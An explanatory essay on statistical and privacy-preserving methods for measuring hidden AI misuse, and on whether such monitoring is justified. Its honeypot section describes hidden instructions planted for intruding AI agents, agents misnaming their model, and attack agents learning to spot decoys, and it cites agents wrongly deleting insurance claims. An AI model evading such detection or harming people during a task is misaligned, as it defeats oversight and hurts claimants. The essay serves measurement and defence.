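Sometimes a study looks for a kind of misuse and finds none. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no cases among n randomly chosen conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so researchers take 3/n as the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval, a shortcut called the rule of three. A reviewer who finds no misuse in 3,000 conversations can say that the rate is probably below 0.1%.

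The limit applies only to the population sampled. If the 3,000 conversations came from the visible 40% of use, the upper bound for all use is 60.04%, the same as when the study found one case per thousand. Finding no cases in a million conversations would lower it only to about 60.0001%.

*Missing data as data* makes a similar point about burglary, comparing a city where 99% of people say they have not been burgled with one where only 10% say so. If everyone who answers is truthful and we assume nothing about those who stay silent, up to 1% of people could be victims in the first city and up to 90% in the second.

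Finding zero cases can mislead even within the sample. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging medical evidence, advises readers who meet the claim that "no serious adverse effects were seen" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. All three questions matter for AI. If a classifier recognises only half of all misuse, the limit doubles to 6/n. If the 3,000 conversations came from only 100 people, the study can't exclude the possibility that 3% of people misuse the model. A sample from one week can easily miss a campaign that starts the following week.

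### Estimating a hidden total from overlapping lists

Researchers can sometimes compare incomplete lists to estimate how many cases are missing from all of them. Ecologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count wild animals. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) applies a recent version to deaths in Gaza.

Suppose a model provider has a list of 200 groups that use AI for fraud, a security company has a list of 150, and 30 groups are on both. The provider's list then includes 20% of the groups that the security company knows about. If it also includes 20% of all the groups that exist, there must be 1,000 of them:

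total ≈ first list × second list / overlap = 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000

The two lists name 320 different groups, so 680 remain unknown.

Now suppose another 2,000 groups use only local models and leave nothing that the security company would recognise as AI. They can't appear on either list. The lists and their overlap don't change, so the estimate is still 1,000, but the true total is 3,000.

More sophisticated statistics can't fix this. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, show that every such estimate needs an assumption about how the listed cases relate to the unlisted ones, and that this assumption can't be tested using the lists. Two models can fit the same lists equally well and give very different totals. When no suitable assumption is available, they recommend giving no estimate. Johndrow, Lum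 and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, propose the more modest goal of estimating only the number of cases whose chance of appearing on at least one list is above some threshold. In the fraud example, those would be the 1,000 groups. This estimate would help a provider that wants to know how many groups its investigators are still missing, but it would leave out the 2,000 with local models.

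The lists also need to be independent, and in this field they often aren't. OpenAI shares information about the accounts it bans with other companies, and it connected one of its cases to an operation that Anthropic had exposed. If tips like these doubled the overlap to 60 while both lists stayed the same length, the estimate would fall from 1,000 groups to 500.

### Which published claims hold up

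The safest inference from visible use is a minimum count. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules. If it identified them correctly, there were at least that many across all AI use, because unseen cases can only add to the number.

A rate found in a usage study applies to the population that the researchers sampled. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude for signs that the model might distort users' beliefs or values, or lead them to act against their values. It found severe potential for this in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. If the study's labels are accurate, this is good evidence about consumer chats with Claude. Applying the rate to AI assistants in general requires an assumption about what people use the others for, because the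 study found much higher rates in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The rate would probably be lower than the study's average for a coding agent and higher for a companion app.

Ratios between two kinds of use are less reliable. OpenAI estimated in the same 2025 report that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for scams. That ratio may not hold for AI as a whole, because scammers have good reason to work elsewhere, while people who receive a suspicious message have no reason to hide their question. If scammers used other models twice for every time they used ChatGPT, and people checking for scams used only ChatGPT, a ratio of three to one on ChatGPT would be one to one overall.

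OpenAI also found no evidence that its models had given the attackers it caught novel offensive capabilities. This is a useful finding about those attackers in 2025, but it applies to all attackers only if the ones OpenAI missed were no better at using AI. That is hard to believe, since attackers who are good at using AI are probably also better at avoiding detection. Applying the finding to late 2026 also requires assuming that more than a year of progress in AI made no difference, which is clearly false.

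## Measuring hidden use without reading it, and whether to try

The bounds on hidden misuse will stay wide until somebody collects data on the unseen use. Several methods can produce a count without showing anyone the prompts behind it, and a few are already used on a large scale, though mostly for questions unrelated to AI misuse.

### Totals that hide each company's figure

Suppose three insurers want to know how many claims their AI agents wrongly deleted in total last month, but none wants the others to learn its own figure. Each insurer adds a large random number to its count, then sends the disguised count to a server and the random number to an independent third party.

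| Insurer | True count | Random number | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8,112 | 8,116 |
| B | 0 | 3,950 | 3,950 |
| C | 7 | 6,401 | 6,408 |
| Total | 11 | 18,463 | 18,474 |

The third party adds up the random numbers and gives the server only their total. The server subtracts 18,463 from 18,474 and gets 11, without learning any insurer's count. This is a simple form of secure aggregation.

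Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts* describes the same procedure for salaries. Employers in Greater Boston have used it since 2015 to measure pay gaps, and the gap between men and women shrank from 21 cents on the dollar in 2023 to 12 cents in 2025, according to Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026). Massachusetts now requires employers with 100 or more workers to submit pay data and chose the university's platform for the resulting reports.

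A trial at MIT came closer to the insurers' problem. MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* reports that seven large companies pooled encrypted records of 50 security incidents. All seven said they blocked unauthorised ports (the numbered channels through which computers exchange data), yet attacks through such ports caused many of the largest losses. Pooled records can therefore show that defences work less well than companies believe.

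A related method could help detect a thief who steals API keys from three insurers and sends ten suspicious requests with each. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) shows how institutions can, without handing over their full logs, find internet addresses that contacted several of them. In the Canadian programme that prompted the work, institutions still send their logs in readable form.

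Secure aggregation can't correct a false count or make companies define errors in the same way. The server and the third party could also collude. With only three members, any two can subtract their own figures from the total to get the third's. The method also doesn't remove the legal risk, because the insurer still has to keep a count of its own errors. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* still listed privacy-preserving incident sharing as something the AI field needed to develop.

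### Analysis inside sealed hardware

Aggregation combines existing counts. Software has to process raw text to count the topics in it, and confidential computing lets it do so in sealed hardware that outsiders can check by remote attestation.

Google uses this design in Recorder, a transcription app for its Pixel phones. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, explain the steps:

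1. The phone of a user who has opted in encrypts some transcripts and attaches a list of the processing steps it permits.
2. A key service, itself in sealed hardware, releases the decryption key only to programs on that list.
3. A small open-weight model, Gemma 3 4B, sorts each transcript into a topic such as "business meeting".
4. The software adds up the topics, adds random noise and releases only the noisy totals.

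The same design could count topics or misuse in business traffic. Under Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the providers' software already scans text that their staff can't read, so a usage study would mainly need the customer's consent and a new question for the software to answer.

The weak points are mostly in the hardware. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, acknowledge that their system doesn't yet prevent leaks through side channels, such as the timing of a program or the length of an encrypted file. Outsiders also can't verify that Google deletes uploads on time. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, expect researchers to keep finding hardware flaws, so they add a layer of encryption that hides individual data even if the hardware fails. Google plans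 to use their method to learn how well SafetyCore, Android's on-device safety service, detects threats. That would provide a rare count of safety events on people's own devices, though only those that take part.

### Noise that hides one person

An exact total can still give somebody away. If a company publishes a count of 41 one day and 42 the next, and only one person joined in between, everyone knows what that person did. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise. A method M has ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and any set of results E,

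Pr[M(x) in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) in E]

Adding or removing one record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 4% when ε = 0.04, but can multiply it by up to 2.7 when ε = 1.

The largest published example for AI use is probably a study of image generation. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*) analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations from early 2026 without looking at any prompts or images. All their statistics together had an ε of at most 0.04 per conversation. They used Urania, which Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025, *Urania*) designed as an alternative to Clio. Clio relies partly on instructing a model to leave out private details, while Urania's guarantee holds even if the model doesn't follow its instructions.

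Protection per conversation is weaker than protection per person. Someone with 100 conversations in the data has a combined ε of up to 4, which allows a factor of about 55. Recorder's guarantee may have the same weakness. Lagzdin and Ramage describe it as covering a user, but Cheu and colleagues say in their technical paper that it covers one upload, which is the same only if each person uploads once.

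Like Clio's minimum cluster sizes, this protection hides rare behaviour. Urania skips a cluster if its noisy size falls below a threshold, and Tucker-Ray and colleagues dropped clusters of fewer than 50 conversations. Tandon's (2026) conference slides on the Recorder system appear to show "business meeting" passing such a test while "alien encounter" stays unpublished.

This problem is smaller if researchers name the category in advance. Suppose 40 users ask for help with a particular poison. A standard noisy count with ε = 1 would usually be within two or three of 40. At ε = 0.04, the noise would typically be about 35, nearly as large as the count. But researchers can only count categories they have thought of, and the total still includes the classifier's false alarms, which nobody can check.

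### A survey that protects the respondent

People can also add the noise themselves, so they don't have to trust whoever collects the answers. Warner's *Randomized Response* (1965) proposed giving each respondent a spinner that the interviewer can't see.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many employees have put customer data into an AI tool without their employer's knowledge. With probability 0.75 the spinner points to "I have done this", and otherwise to "I have not done this". The employee says only whether the chosen statement is true. If π is the true share who have done it, then

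share who say yes = 0.75π + 0.25(1 − π) = 0.25 + 0.5π

If 30% say yes, π = (0.30 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 10%. Among 1,000 employees, 75 of the 100 who have done it would say yes, and so would 225 of the 900 who haven't. Someone who says yes therefore has only a 25% chance of having done it, so an employer who saw the answers could prove very little.

This method needs a larger sample. The variance of the estimate is 0.3 × 0.7 / (0.5² × n) = 0.84/n, compared with 0.1 × 0.9 / n = 0.09/n for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. With 1,000 respondents, the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 16%, compared with 8% to 12% for the direct question. Matching the direct question's precision would take about 9,300 people.

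People don't always answer a direct question honestly. If half of those who have done it deny it, the direct survey's estimate will be about 5% however many people respond. In that case, Warner's method has the smaller average squared error once there are more than about 320 respondents. This assumes that people trust the spinner, which Warner treated as a question for experiments. A doping survey described in DRZE's *Randomized response* replaced the spinner with the birthday of each participant's mother, because the researchers didn't know that date.

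The method fails for very rare behaviour. If one person in 1,000 misuses a local model, estimating that rate to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 2.9 million respondents, compared with 3,800 for a direct survey that everyone answered truthfully. Someone with a serious crime to hide can also decline the interview, or ignore the spinner and give the innocent answer.

### Official business surveys

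Governments can reach companies that no AI provider's study includes. In a regular, nationally representative survey, 17% to 20% of American firms said they were using AI between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) puts the figure at 18% for the winter, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

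Surveys of individuals give a higher number. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41% of individuals in another survey used generative AI for work in November 2025. If the two surveys covered the same workers, at least 9% of workers (41 − 32) would be using AI at firms that report no use. Their coverage differs, since the business survey leaves out government offices, for example. But the gap suggests that the managers who fill in the business survey often don't know whether their staff use AI.

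In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking whether it used AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026), so figures from before and after the change aren't comparable.

The same form could include a question about how often staff had to undo an agent's work. The answer would include the correction to claim 4471 only if the person responding for the insurer had heard of it.

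### Decoy servers

A decoy server, or honeypot, looks like a badly protected computer and records what intruders do to it. It can't sample ordinary use, but it can observe attackers who run a model on their own machines, because their agents eventually have to connect to other people's computers.

Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, hid instructions for AI agents in the text their servers displayed. An intruder that followed them within about 1.7 seconds was probably a model, since ordinary attack software wouldn't understand the instructions and a person couldn't type that fast. In about three months they recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight possible AI agents. The count ended in January 2025 and is now mostly useful as a baseline.

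Newer decoys are designed to identify the model. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes services that release fake credentials only after the visitor writes a short explanation of a change. Models differ in their wording and in the details they include, and some give their names when the service asks. In controlled tests with 15 models, the method identified the right one about 90% of the time. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, their writing style still helped identify the model.

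Agents can also learn to recognise decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite an attack agent that identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions listed the clues, and in 19% when they did not. Data from decoys is therefore most likely to miss the most capable attackers.

Other decoys pose as exposed model servers. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reports 91,403 attack sessions on fake Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026. Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI* counted tens of thousands of requests that only checked whether a server was running and which models it had. Some decoys also record what intruders ask a model to do. In Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them*, one intruder asked for an erotic novel and another for help with a microprocessor's documentation. These prompts come from people looking for free computing and may have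 little in common with what the owners of real servers ask.

### Audits of a deployer's records

An independent auditor could sample the insurer's agent jobs and compare each with the claim file. This is the only method here that could show whether the agent made the right decision, because the insurer has both the log and the outcome.

The auditor may not need to see the files. OpenMined's *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with PETs* describes a system in which a researcher proposes a question, the owner approves it, and the researcher receives only the answer. In a trial described in *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025), four outside researchers analysed more than 80 million data points from the recommendation systems of LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion without seeing raw user data. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* reports a small test it ran with the UK AI Security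 Institute and Anthropic. The test used sealed hardware to put confidential biology questions to a model, so it concerned the model's abilities and not anyone's use of it.

A random sample alone would often miss the insurer's problem. If one job in 10,000 contains a wrong deletion, an auditor who checks 400 jobs has a 4% chance of finding one. The auditor would do better to start with claims that staff restored by hand, then add a random sample to look for errors that nobody noticed. The owner can still defeat the audit by refusing the awkward question, supplying incomplete records or deleting the logs early.

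### What each method reaches

Differential privacy isn't in the table because it protects counts from other methods and doesn't reach any additional users.

| Method | Business API traffic, including ZDR | Agents inside companies | Open-weight models on company servers | A person with a model at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | Alert counts, if companies join | Error counts, if companies record them | The same | No |
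| Sealed hardware | Topics and alerts, with consent | The same, if the deployer submits logs | The same | Volunteers only |
| Randomised response | Staff who know what they use | Poorly, since staff may not see the agent's work | Staff who know | Willing respondents only |
| Business survey | Whether firms use AI, and for what | The same | The same, if the respondent knows | No |
| Decoys | Attackers only | Attackers, or agents that stray | Attackers, and intruders looking for free use | Only if the person attacks a decoy |
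| Audit | Wherever the customer keeps logs | Yes, including outcomes | Yes, if logs exist | No |

None of these methods can measure use by someone who runs a model at home and is determined to hide it. That person can refuse surveys, use software that sends no usage data, disconnect the computer from the internet and avoid other people's servers.

### Whether anyone should look

Confidentiality is often the first objection to observing private use. *The Web-CLI* (2026), which proposes tools and models that run entirely in the user's browser, points out that nobody can subpoena data from a service provider if the data never left the user's device. This matters to lawyers, doctors and journalists, whose clients and sources may be at risk. The companies that resisted Anthropic's 30-day rule had similar worries about their customers' files.

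Andrew Trask, who leads OpenMined, responded to this kind of worry in a statement to the US Senate. He compared a guard who searches every bag with a dog that reacts only to drugs and learns almost nothing else about what people carry. He argued that privacy technology can limit what AI researchers learn in the same way.

But such a system still examines everyone's data, and its operator can change what it looks for. In Google's Recorder system, developers can change the question they put to the model about each transcript, and the policy that the phone checks doesn't specify the question. A user can verify that only noisy totals come out, but not whether those totals concern meeting notes or political opinions. Publishing every question in advance would address much of this objection.

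Another objection is to surveillance itself. Someone may hesitate to ask about an illness or a trade union if a system counts such questions, even without identifying who asks. For hosted models, the best answer is that classifiers already check the text, so publishing their totals adds little surveillance and gives the public some information about what the classifiers find. That answer doesn't work for a model on a laptop, because nobody checks that text now.

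Large stores of logs are dangerous no matter who keeps them. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites a DeepSeek database of over a million log entries, including chat histories and API secrets, that anyone could open without a password. The paper argues for oversight in which the checker learns only that a claim is true. A provider could reduce the danger more simply by counting requests as they arrive and briefly keeping the text of only 1,000 flagged requests, chosen at random, to check for false alarms. A leak would then expose 1,000 requests instead of millions.

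The dispute is sharpest over models run on computers that only their owners control. SentinelLABS accepts that open-weight models allow research and flexibility that hosted services can't match. It also warns of a "governance inversion", in which a few laboratories supply the models while responsibility for their use is spread across thousands of homes and server rooms. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne, its parent company, compared the situation to an iceberg. LexisNexis reports that the researchers could read the system prompts of about a quarter of the models they observed, and judged that 7.5% of those prompts could enable harm.

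Owners can reply that the remedy for an exposed server is to close it, which doesn't require anyone to read or count its prompts. They can also object that compulsory reporting from all local software would mostly cover people who obey the law. Anyone can remove the reporting from open-source software, and the people who most want to hide their use have the most reason to do so. This seems to me the most convincing argument against trying to measure use at home.

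On the other side, Anthropic defended its retention rule by citing sophisticated attacks, and the Internet Watch Foundation's evidence shows offenders choosing local models because companies keep data. These harms are severe, but they justify investigating particular suspects more than measuring everyone, because a noisy total doesn't identify an offender or protect a victim. Measurement can still help governments decide how much to spend on defences, since a count that rose from 40 to 400 in a year would be an important warning.

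Accountability is a stronger reason to measure what organisations do. In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025), Kendrea Beers and Helen Toner argue for routine outside scrutiny of AI systems that affect people's lives. They accept that owners have legitimate concerns about privacy, security and trade secrets, but think privacy technology can address many of these. A sceptic could answer that if owners must approve each question, they will approve only the comfortable ones. The law would probably have to specify some questions that companies must answer, such as how often their staff reversed an agent's decision.

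Cotra's argument that evidence about risk should be public also applies here, because voters and regulators can't judge a danger that only companies can measure. But if only careful companies volunteer, the published error rate will be too low, which could mislead voters and regulators and delay rules for careless companies. Anyone who publishes a rate should therefore state what share of use it covers and who declined to take part.

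The case for measuring AI use is much stronger for the insurer than for the programmer with a laptop. The insurer's agent decides whether other people get their money, and those people can't check its decisions. The insurer also probably has the records already. Measuring the programmer's use would require new monitoring on a private machine, and would mostly reveal routine work such as repairing a script.
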